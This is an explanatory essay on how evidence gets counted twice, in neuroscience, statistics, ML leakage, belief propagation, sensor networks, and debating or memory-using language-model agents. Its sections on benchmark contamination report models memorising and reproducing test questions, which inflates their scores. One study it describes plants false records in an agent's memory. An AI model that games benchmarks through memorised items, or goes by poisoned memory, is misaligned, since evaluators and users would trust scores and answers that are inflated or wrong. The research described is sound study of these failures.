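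Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, using scans of people looking at pictures of objects. The people judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between conditions, and only afterwards divided the scans into a training half and a test half. They then tried to tell from these voxels which task a person was doing. They seemed to succeed more than 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

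Replacing the brain scans with random numbers gave equivalent results. The selection had kept voxels whose noise happened to follow the same pattern in both halves of the data, so splitting the data afterward did not give an independent test. Correcting the selection reduced accuracy to chance, both on the random numbers and when identifying the task from the real scans. The category of object a person was looking at could still be identified from the real scans, but with about 75% accuracy instead of over 90%.

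The error can also be smaller. In a simulation, the researchers created a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, then used the same data to test for a difference between A and B. The test should have given a false alarm in about 5 of 100 runs, but it did so in 20 of them.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, or 42%, and another 20 had too little detail to tell. A paper's main claim might not depend on the distorted result, so they did not conclude that all 57 were wrong.

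Dividing subjects into groups can have the same effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes an experiment in which a treatment leaves the average firing rate of a set of neurons unchanged. The researchers then group the neurons by how active they were beforehand and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some neurons were quiet beforehand only by chance and would have become more active without any treatment.

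One remedy is to select the voxels or neurons using separate data. Another is to select them by a criterion that is statistically independent of the later test, although that independence can be hard to guarantee.

### Bayesian checks that rarely fail

Bayesian analysts often use a posterior predictive check to test whether a model could have produced their data. They fit the model, simulate many datasets from it, and see whether some feature of the real data looks extreme compared with the same feature in the simulated datasets.

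A check that compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model is too easy to pass, because the model has already been fitted to the real data. If a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, a model fitted with a flat prior simulates sets of ten tosses with an average of 6.7 heads, so seven looks ordinary. For any number of heads h, the simulated average is 10(h+1)/12, which is always within one of h, so a check on the number of heads can't fail.

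When a model is right, a calibrated check should give a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of cases (Li and Huggins, 2022, *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*). Posterior predictive checks, which test a model on the data used to fit it, tend to give p-values that bunch around 0.5 instead, so they often miss a bad model. Some statisticians, including Andrew Gelman, defend these checks as a way to describe which features of the data a model can reproduce, which doesn't require calibrated p-values.

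Li and Huggins propose fitting the model to one part of the data and checking it against the rest. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) describes a similar method and compares it to the intrinsic Bayes factor, which uses part of the data to form a prior and only the rest to compare hypotheses. Aitkin's posterior Bayes factor uses all the data for both.

A single split can still miss some faults. If a model gets the average right but assumes too much spread in the data, a split check on the average will almost never reject it, however excessive the spread. Li and Huggins therefore also propose dividing the data into many parts, checking each one, and testing whether the resulting p-values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. This works better than a single split for large datasets and subtle faults, but worse for small datasets and obvious faults.

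### Leakage in machine-learning-based science

Researchers in many sciences now train a machine-learning model and present its accuracy as a finding. Leakage occurs when the way they collect or process the data gives the model an advantage it would not have on new cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, compiled earlier reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. These numbers probably understate the problem, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. They also don't give an overall rate, because the reviews covered fields where someone had looked for errors.

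Several kinds of leakage are double-counting in the sense used here. Some researchers have no separate test set. Others use the whole dataset to choose the model's inputs and split it afterwards, as in the voxel example. Some datasets contain duplicates that end up on both sides of the split. In one study, tissue samples from the same patient appeared in both the training and the test data, although the researchers wanted to make predictions about new patients. This is another case of pseudoreplication, and it inflates the test score.

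Other kinds of leakage don't involve double-counting. A model that predicts high blood pressure from whether a patient takes blood-pressure drugs, for example, uses information that would make the prediction pointless.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars. They found leakage in every paper in their review that claimed complex machine-learning models were much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone, so they recommend that researchers answer 21 questions about how they kept the test data separate.

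### Test questions in a language model's training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where questions and answers from public benchmarks circulate. Test questions can therefore end up in the training data, which is called benchmark contamination. If a model answers one of these questions correctly, that may show only that it has memorised the question.

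*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the effect of deliberate contamination by comparing two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary examples, and the other was also trained on three copies of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean version.

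*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four recent Chinese models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the official answers, and one reproduced a spelling mistake. The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

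| Model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a coding test | Reported average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last after the adjustment. The adjustment probably lowers scores too much, because a model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval, for example, is under 4%, which can't be its real ability. But the method counts only exact matches, so it misses any question that a model memorised in other words.

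Other recent measurements showed much less inflation. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) tested models on an Indian university entrance exam, comparing their scores on the 2019–2024 exams with their scores on the new 2025 exam. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 5 points lower on the new exam, while open models scored about the same or slightly higher. With only 190 new questions, the standard error on a score of 80% is about 3 points, so chance could explain much of these drops. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and concepts in a set of logic puzzles with new ones. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phi4 and Gemma3 showed no significant sign of contamination, but Falcon3's fell significantly.

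Contamination can also inflate scores without changing which models look best. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 older public models answered original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The models' rankings on the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When models have memorised a test to a similar degree, their scores rise together. In a simulation, the ranking changed meaningfully only when half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half the questions.

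The advantage was this uneven for ERNIE, and it can also be uneven when a test asks about events that some models learned about in training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions and found a gap of 35.8% between large cloud-based models and smaller local ones. The gap shrank to 8.9% on questions whose outcomes the models could not already have known.

One remedy is to test models on new material. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) regularly collects new text and measures how well models predict it, while other benchmarks collect recently published problems. But a replacement test can have its own faults. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described that widely used coding test as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July, according to the blog post *The SWE-bench Reliability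 Crisis* (2026), OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation after finding that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

### Repeated tuning against one test

A developer can overfit to a test without training on any of its questions. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and releases the one that scores highest on a test of 1,000 questions. If the versions' scores vary independently, the highest score will average about 83.2%. Versions of the same model usually fail on many of the same questions, so their scores are correlated and the inflation is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75, the highest score averages about 81.6%.

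Developers can also imitate a benchmark's style or write practice problems that resemble it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment with 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly changed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memorised answers may explain part of these drops, and the changes may have made some tasks harder, so the drops don't measure the effect of tuning alone.

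Some evidence suggests that reusing a test set does less harm than feared. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but models that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, and the gaps between models were larger. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that repeated tuning was not the main cause of the drop.

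In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more formal safeguard called the reusable holdout. An analyst can see the training data but not the test data, and submits each model to a program that scores it on both. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the test data. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the test score with random noise added. After a limited number of such differences, the analyst needs fresh test data. The method allows many more rounds of tuning than an ordinary test set, but only if the test data stays private.

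### Related questions and narrow error bars

Test results can seem more precise than they are, even when none of the test data was used to build the model. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. If an analysis treats the questions as independent, it counts each passage several times.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. Let n be the number of questions, sᵢ the score on question i, and s̄ the average score. Then

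(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. The average score stays the same either way.

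| Test | Related questions | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | Several about one passage | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Several about one passage | 1.10 |

Miller calculated these ratios from the results of real models. The effective number of questions is the actual number divided by the square of the ratio. MGSM has 2,500 questions (250 problems, each in ten languages), which provide about as much information as 700 independent questions. For DROP, the effective number is about a ninth of the actual one.

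Asking a model the same question repeatedly also adds less evidence than it seems to. Averaging the repeated answers reduces the effect of randomness in the model's responses, but not the uncertainty that comes from having a limited set of questions. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty varies evenly, asking each question K times multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3, so no number of repeats can reduce it below a third of its original value. Evaluators should therefore average the answers for each question before calculating the error.

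Using the same questions helps when comparing two models. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong, much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. If the models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate sets of questions. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

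### Can tuning data confirm a climate model?

The remedies so far mostly use separate data to build and test a model, but some philosophers deny that this is always necessary. The dispute concerns climate models, which contain quantities that physics alone doesn't determine, such as the cooling effect of aerosols (small airborne particles that come partly from industry). Scientists often tune these quantities until the model fits past temperatures, and many hold that the fit then can't count as evidence for the model.

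How closely climate modelers tune their models to twentieth-century warming is also disputed. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that one major set of models simulated from 0.25 to 1.17°C of warming over the century, too wide a range for the models to have been precisely tuned to that trend.

Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that the same data can properly be used both to tune a model and to confirm it. A model with an unknown setting is a family of specific models, one for each value of the setting. Bayes' rule measures how well the family predicted the data by averaging over every setting, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand. The same calculation shows which settings fit best, so a single update uses the data for both purposes.

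The coin example from the previous section uses the same ten tosses for both purposes. They update the estimate of the unknown bias, giving the Beta(8,4) posterior, and they also favour a fair coin over one of unknown bias by 1.3 to 1. The mistake would be to judge the unknown-bias hypothesis only by its best-fitting value, 0.7. That would reverse the result to about 2.3 to 1 against the fair coin, because it gives the hypothesis full credit for a value chosen after seeing the tosses.

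Steele and Werndl's main real-world example is a 2002 study that compared climate models with only human influences to models that also included natural ones. The researchers tried many values for the aerosol effect and for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. All the best-fitting versions included natural influences, so the temperature record both favoured the models with those influences and narrowed the range of plausible aerosol effects.

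The philosopher John Worrall holds the stricter view that data used to fix a theory's free settings support only that version of the theory, not the general theory behind it. Steele and Werndl agree when everyone already accepts the general theory, since nothing can raise its probability further. But they argue that the data can favour one of two competing general theories, because it may fit better on average or need more plausible settings.

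They do accept that updating twice on the same data is a mistake. Scientists who already knew the temperature record when they judged a model plausible may have counted the record as evidence for the model in that judgement. Like the economists in the previous section, these scientists can't easily say what they would have believed if they hadn't known the record.

Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher’s Look at Model-Tuning*, argues that under certain conditions a successful prediction confirms a model more strongly than a fit to data used to build it. One reason to think so is that a model's errors can cancel out in the data used to build it. A climate model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide can still match past warming if its aerosols cool too much, but its predictions will go wrong if aerosol pollution falls while carbon dioxide keeps rising.

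Steele and Werndl softened their earlier position in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), concluding that some statistical methods, notably cross-validation, support part of the case for separate data. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will predict new cases similar to those in the existing data, whereas the Bayesian comparison measures which hypothesis the existing data favour. A tuned climate model can do well on both and still be wrong about a future climate unlike any in the record.

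## Evidence that travels round a network and returns

When people or machines exchange conclusions, evidence can return to its source without anyone meaning to reuse it. Suppose Ana hears that a bridge is unsafe and tells Ben, who tells Carla, who then warns Ana. Ana may take this as confirmation, although the warning came from what she told Ben. Carla may not know where Ben heard it, and the story has probably changed a little on the way, which makes it look even more like a separate report.

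### Two sensors that swap estimates

The effect is easy to calculate for two thermometers in the same room. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. To combine independent estimates, we average them, weighting each by its precision, and the precision of the result is the sum of their precisions.

Two thermometers each start with one reading of precision 1. They swap readings and each takes the average, which has precision 2. When they swap again, each receives the same average it already has. If it treats that as independent evidence, it adds 2 and 2 to get 4. A third swap gives 8. The true precision is still 2, because there are only two readings.

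| Swaps | True precision | Naive precision | Stated standard deviation | How often the stated 95% interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 83% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 0.03 | 7% |

The estimate stops changing after the first swap and the thermometers agree, so nothing looks wrong. The false precision starts to matter when new evidence arrives. If a third thermometer adds an independent reading after ten swaps, that reading should get a third of the weight in the new average, but the naive calculation gives it less than a thousandth.

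The estimate can also go wrong immediately if the exchange is lopsided. Suppose the first thermometer sends its reading to the second, which averages the two readings and sends back the result. If the first then averages in its own reading again, that reading gets two-thirds of the weight instead of half. The stated precision is 3, but the actual precision is 1.8, slightly worse than that of the plain average.

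The first thermometer could avoid this by subtracting its own contribution from whatever comes back. Belief propagation builds that subtraction into every message.

### What a message leaves out

Belief propagation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, calculates probabilities for many related unknowns at once. Each unknown is a node in a network, and a link joins two nodes that are directly related. The algorithm passes messages between nodes along the links until the messages stop changing.

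Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, describes the message from node X to node Y as, roughly, the probability of each state of Y given the information that X has and Y does not. To compute it, X multiplies its own evidence by the messages from all its neighbours except Y, then uses the link to convert the result into probabilities for Y:

message from X to Y ∝ Σ (link between X and Y) × (evidence at X) × (messages to X from every neighbour except Y)

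The sum is over the possible states of X. Multiplying X's evidence by the messages from all its neighbours, this time including Y, gives the probabilities for X.

In a simple example, three fields in a row, A, B and C, are each either healthy or infected with a crop disease, with even odds beforehand. Neighbouring fields are in the same state nine times in ten. A test on field A has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of infection, which raises the probability that A is infected to 80%. The message from A to B raises B's probability to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, and the same calculation gives 69% for C.

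Nobody has tested B or C, so when B leaves out what came from A, its message back to A is 50–50 and A stays at 80%. If B sent back its full 74% instead, the link would turn this into 69% for A, or odds of 2.25. Multiplying those by A's odds of 4 gives 9, a probability of 90%, so one exchange would have raised A's probability by ten points by counting A's own test again.

Belief propagation is exact on a tree, a network with only one path between any two nodes, as long as each node's message to a neighbour leaves out what that neighbour sent it. Cutting the link between neighbouring nodes X and Y would split the tree into two pieces. The evidence in X's message to Y comes from X's piece, and the rest of Y's evidence comes from Y's piece, so the two can't overlap and each observation reaches each node exactly once.

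The method requires a different message for every neighbour, which isn't always practical. Raju and Pitkow (2016), in *Inference by Reparameterization in Neural Population Codes*, point out that nerve cells can't readily send different signals to many different targets. Some earlier models of the brain ignored this problem, and the resulting overcounting often made them less accurate than cruder methods.

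### Why loops defeat it

Suppose that field C also borders field A, with a link of the same strength. The test result goes from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. In its message to A, C leaves out what A sent it directly, but not what A sent through B. The result also travels round in the other direction.

A's probability rises from 80% to 93% after one lap each way, passes 95% on the second lap and settles at 95.9%. The correct probability is still 80%, because there is only one test and the links don't favour either state. The inflation levels off because a lap through three imperfect links roughly halves the returning signal. The inflation in the thermometer example had no such limit, because both thermometers were measuring exactly the same thing.

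Weiss explains the error by unrolling the loop into a chain that runs A, B, C, A, B, C and so on. Each repeat of a field has its own copy of that field's evidence. A chain is a tree, so belief propagation gives the right answer for the chain, but the chain contains the same test many times.

Every observation in the loop appears about equally often in the chain, which resembles entering a whole dataset several times. As with the coin tosses, the favoured answer can stay the same. Weiss proved that in a network with a single loop and two possible states per node, every node in the loop gets a probability that is generally wrong but on the correct side of 50%. This guarantee fails for nodes with more than two states. A variant of the method that looks for the most probable combination of states finds it in any single-loop network, provided that the messages converge.

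The speed at which they settle also reveals the amount of double-counting. Let r be the size of each lap's change in the messages as a fraction of the previous lap's change, once the messages are close to settling. If q is the probability that belief propagation gives for a two-state node in the loop, and r is positive, as it is here, the correct probability is

[q + r(1−q)]/(1+r)

In the three fields, r is 0.21 and q is 0.959, so the formula gives 0.80. This correction works because every piece of evidence was inflated in the same way.

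Nodes outside the loop don't have that protection, because they combine evidence from inside the loop that has been counted many times with evidence from elsewhere that has been counted once. This gives the loop's evidence too much weight relative to the rest. In one of Weiss's simulations, the probability at a node outside the loop ended up on the wrong side of 50%.

### Networks with many loops

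Most useful networks have many loops, and there is no comparable formula for them in general. In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013, originally 1999) tested how accurate the method was on four such networks. One had the layered structure common in image analysis, one was a small invented network of diseases and symptoms, and a third, ALARM, was for monitoring patients in intensive care. The fourth, QMR-DT, was a real diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings.

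On the first three networks the messages always settled, after an average of 9 to 15 rounds, and the probabilities were close to the exact ones. On QMR-DT the messages failed to settle in any of the four patient cases with known exact answers. Nearly every disease's probability alternated between two quite different values.

The messages' failure to settle in QMR-DT seems to have come more from low prior probabilities than from the network's size. Diseases in QMR-DT typically have priors of about one in a thousand. When the researchers replaced these with random values between 0 and 1, the messages settled in all four cases and the answers were good. When they gave the small invented network low priors, it began to oscillate. Averaging the two alternating values gave poor results. Damping the messages sometimes made them settle on wrong answers, which removed the warning that a failure to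 settle would have given.

*Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (Bouttier, Jardri and Denève, 2024) presents a more recent method that tries to cancel the returning evidence. It adjusts how much of the recipient's message each node subtracts, and scales down beliefs that loops have amplified. The program learns these settings for each network, either from examples with known answers or by reducing redundancy between messages. The method was much more accurate than ordinary belief propagation on networks of two-state nodes.

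The theory is clearer when the unknowns follow normal distributions, as temperature estimates often do. In *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology*, Weiss and Freeman (1999) proved that if the messages converge, belief propagation gives the correct mean for every node, however many loops the network has. The variances are generally wrong, because a node's correct variance is the sum of its covariances with all the copies of itself in the unrolled network, and belief propagation includes only the first term.

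They ran the method on a grid of 625 points, about a fifth of which had measurements. The means matched the exact answers to the limits of the computer's arithmetic, but the variances were too small. The errors in the variances were modest here, with a median of 0.018 when the true variances averaged 0.322, and were largest at the points where the messages settled most slowly. Someone mapping temperatures could use these results as they are, but choosing where to put the next thermometer requires more care because it depends on the variances.

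The best-known success of message passing with loops is turbo decoding, which corrects errors in radio and other transmissions. The sender adds two sets of check bits to the data, shuffling the data before computing the second set. At the receiving end, two decoders, each using one set of check bits, take turns estimating the log-odds that each bit is a 1. Each decoder subtracts from its estimate what the other decoder supplied and what both can read directly from the signal. It then passes on the remainder, which engineers call extrinsic information.

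Evidence can still return by longer routes, but the shuffling spreads it widely, so little of it comes back soon. The decoder also only has to choose 0 or 1 for each bit, so some overconfidence does no harm. Murphy and colleagues describe turbo decoding as equivalent to belief propagation on a network with loops, and say it performs close to the theoretical limit.

### Data incest

Engineers who connect sensors into networks call the unintended reuse of a measurement "data incest". It can happen even when no message returns to its sender. Suppose sensors A, B and C each take an independent reading with a precision of 1. A sends its reading to B and C, which each average it with their own reading and send the result to D. D receives two estimates of precision 2 and, if it treats them as independent, reports a precision of 4 for their average. The actual precision is 2.67, because the average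 combines only three readings and gives A's half the weight. Weighting the three readings equally would give a precision of 3.

One way to prevent this is to connect the sensors in a tree. Crick and Pfeffer (2012) note in *Loopy Belief Propagation as a Basis for Communication in Sensor Networks* that the distributed Kalman filter, the usual method for sharing estimates among a robot's sensors, requires a tree and that this requirement rules out many useful applications. Losing one link in a tree also cuts off part of the network.

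One proposal for sensor networks uses belief propagation despite the loops. One test simulated fire detection with 100 clusters of sensors in a square grid. When half the nodes communicated ten times as often as the others, the method reached the same probabilities as it did with regular communication. Irregular timing therefore needn't worsen the errors that the loops cause, though those errors remain.

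Another solution is to give every reading an ID, so that D can detect that A's reading has arrived twice. This is exact, but the lists of readings grow as they travel, and small battery-powered sensors may not be able to store or send them. Engineers can also use covariance intersection, which combines estimates without overstating their certainty, even when nobody knows how much they overlap.

The same problem affects systems that rate people or companies by combining recommendations. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty: Evidence-Based Subjective Logic* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) discusses a method that records the amounts of evidence for and against a claim, p and n, and calculates the remaining uncertainty as 2/(p+n+2). A seller with eight good transactions has an uncertainty of 0.2. If two friends pass on the same eight transactions and the system counts them as sixteen,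 the uncertainty falls to 0.11. To avoid this double-counting, the standard version of the method sometimes has to discard part of the network's information.

### Persuasion bias

People rarely know the full network through which opinions reach them. In 2003 the economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel used the term "persuasion bias" for people's failure to allow for repetition in what they hear. In their model, people talk to the same contacts over many rounds, and each time they average the beliefs they hear with their own. This is reasonable in the first round, when every belief is new. In later rounds people keep using the same weights, although much of what they hear repeats information they have already counted.

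The group eventually agrees, but a person's influence on the result depends on their position in the network as well as on how much they know. Suppose five colleagues have equally good information. Four of them talk only to the fifth, who talks to all of them, and everyone gives equal weight to their own belief and each belief they hear. Each colleague's starting belief should get 20% of the weight in the final consensus, but the fifth colleague's gets 38% and the others' get 15% each.

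DeMarzo and colleagues also showed that, as discussion goes on, people's disagreements on many issues tend to line up along a single dimension, such as left and right. This happens even if the issues are logically unrelated, because the same people listen to one another about all of them.

To avoid persuasion bias, people would have to subtract their own earlier contributions from what they hear, which requires knowing who has been talking to whom. Speakers can't easily do this for them, because a person addressing a meeting can't leave out something different for each listener.

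### Language models that debate

AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps. They increasingly read and build on one another's conclusions. An agent usually writes one message for all the others, so it has the same difficulty as the speaker at the meeting.

Suppose ten agents take turns writing in a shared document. Each has one independent piece of evidence of equal strength, and each adds it to all the conclusions already there as if those were independent too. The second agent's conclusion then has the weight of two pieces of evidence, the third's has the weight of four, and the tenth's has the weight of 512, although there are only ten pieces in total. The tenth agent counts the first agent's evidence 256 times and its own once, so an early mistake would be very hard to correct.

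In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li found that, on seven benchmarks, a simple majority vote accounted for most of the improvement credited to debate.

They explained this with a model in which the agents' beliefs form a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. The process is much like repeatedly drawing a ball at random from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with two red balls for the right answer and one blue ball for a wrong one, the expected share of red after the first draw is (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3, the same as before. But the number of balls grows with each draw, so anyone who treats that number as the amount of evidence becomes more and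 more certain.

This result assumes that agents copy answers in proportion to their popularity, whether right or wrong. If an agent can recognise a valid proof that it couldn't have found, debate will move it towards the truth more often than away from it. Choi and colleagues improved debate by biasing the updates towards correct answers. Agents that have read different documents can also gain by pooling them, just as the thermometers gained from their first swap. So the martingale is a good description only of agents that defer to one another without checking arguments or having separate evidence.

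### Teaching a model to ignore relays

An agent could avoid much of this double-counting if it knew which reports were new and gave the others no extra weight. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether language models can do this when the prompt includes where each report came from. The models answered yes-or-no questions using reports from several sources, whose past accuracy they could see. Some reports contained a new observation, and others only relayed an earlier one.

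The researchers trained two small models, each with about 4 billion parameters, on the correct probabilities for such examples. They then added eight relays in a row, each quoting the model's own previous probability. The odds should have stayed the same, but they drifted by a typical factor of 2.8 in one model and 3.0 in the other. A drift by a factor of 2.8 would move a probability of 70% up to 87% or down to 45%.

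They then trained other copies of the models with a different method that compares pairs of prompts. If two prompts contain the same observations, training penalises any difference in the model's answers, however many relays one of them includes. A new observation should change the log-odds by the same amount whether or not relays came before it. With this method, eight relays changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.1. Errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% in one model and 44% in the other.

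A model could resist relays by ignoring every report, so the researchers also compared the models' responses to reports with the same author and result that differed only in whether they were new or relayed. After ordinary training, the difference in responses was 3% and 7% of the correct size. The new method raised this to 78% and 77%. I think the result of ordinary training is the more worrying part of the study, because the prompts stated which reports were relays and the models had learned to make almost no use of that information. The comparison between training methods is not entirely even, because the new method also showed the models more kinds of examples, including more relays.

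In each of the three rounds of the study's feedback loop, the model's answer returns to it as a report, along with one to three simulated people repeating it. More of them repeat it when the model is more confident and when they have come to trust it more. The new training reduced the various errors in this loop by 65–77% in one model and 79–91% in the other. No real people took part, and the records of where reports came from were always complete and correct, which they rarely are outside a laboratory.

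### Conclusions stored in memory

A single agent can create a loop with its own notes. Many agents have a long-term memory, a store of records they search when a new question comes in. If an agent saves a summary of what it finds there, the next search can return both the original record and the summary.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, measured what this does to later answers. For each of 190 questions, they planted a record containing the answer to a different question. In the first condition, the memory system stored the record once. In the second, it also retrieved the record six times without saving anything. In the third, it saved a new version of the record after each of the six retrievals. All three conditions then received the same verified correction. They tested four memory systems, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash writing the final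 answers.

| History of the planted record | Copies added | Final answers that used it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored once | 0 | 0% | 98% |
| Retrieved six times, nothing saved | 0 | 0% | 98% |
| Retrieved six times, saved each time | 6 | 20–23% | 64–68% |

Looking something up repeatedly did harm only when the result was written back, because the copies filled the limited number of places in the search results and sometimes crowded out the correction. Correcting the original record left these copies in place. The researchers then ran thirty more searches without saving anything, and the old record and its copies were about as prominent at the end as at the beginning.

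They then tried a remedy that groups records by origin and allows only one from each group into the prompt. It also excludes old records that conflict with a verified correction and steers the final answer towards the verified evidence. Average accuracy across the read-only and write-back histories rose from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with another model, Kimi K2.6.

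Removing the copies was not enough to produce this gain. With only the grouping and the exclusion of old records, DeepSeek's accuracy was 63.7%, because the model often had no replacement for the old answer. Adding the verified evidence raised it to 91.2%. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The planted records were always wrong for the question, so the experiment shows how repetition can overwhelm a correction but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

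### Source labels lost in handoffs

When one agent reads the sources and another writes the answer, the second has only what the first passes on. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) studied what happens to information about sources in this handoff. Its 100 scenarios are about invented people, places and things, so that no model could already know the answers. In each scenario, five web pages agree on a fact, such as the year a town was founded, but all ultimately rely on one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. Ninety-six of the scenarios also have a version with at least two independent primary records.

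The researchers call it laundering when a model presents the poorly sourced claim as established. Seven of the twelve models they tested did so in 29–96% of the scenarios, and the other five in 0–5%. Those five still accepted 79–100% of the well-sourced versions, so they weren't simply noncommittal. When the six models that laundered most called a claim established, 79% of their answers explicitly appealed to agreement between sources.

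A low rate of laundering doesn't prove that a model has traced the citations, because it could have relied on clues in the weak source's wording instead. Another test removed those clues by using the same neutral style for every page, so only the citations showed whether the pages had one origin or two.

| Model | Called established with one origin | Called established with two origins |
|---|---|---|
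| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| o3 | 12 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Only the first three changed their answers decisively. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had almost never laundered a claim in the main test, but that was apparently because they noticed the weak source's wording.

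The handoff experiment used four older OpenAI models. Each model read the pages and wrote a summary, then answered the question from the summary alone. In other runs, the summary came with a separate label for the kind of source the claim rested on. The label came either from the same model or from Claude Opus, which had correctly marked all 100 weak cases.

| Model | Weak sources it recognised when asked | Laundered from its summary | Laundered with its own label added | Laundered with Claude Opus's label added |
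|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 of 100 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 of 100 | 78 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 of 100 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 100 | 96 | 73 | 0 |

GPT-4o could nearly always tell that the source was weak, but when it summarised the source, that judgement mostly didn't reach the answer. Adding a one-field label fixed this. With Claude Opus's labels, the four models also accepted all the well-sourced claims, so the labels didn't make them too cautious.

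The label works because the second model follows it, so a wrong label has just as much effect. The researchers repeated the test with a weaker model that wrongly labelled 41 of the 100 weak cases as independent. The four answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 answers with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. The original label also could not describe a reliable source that other pages merely repeat, so the researchers added a count of independent sources to the released version.

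## Retrieved documents that repeat one source

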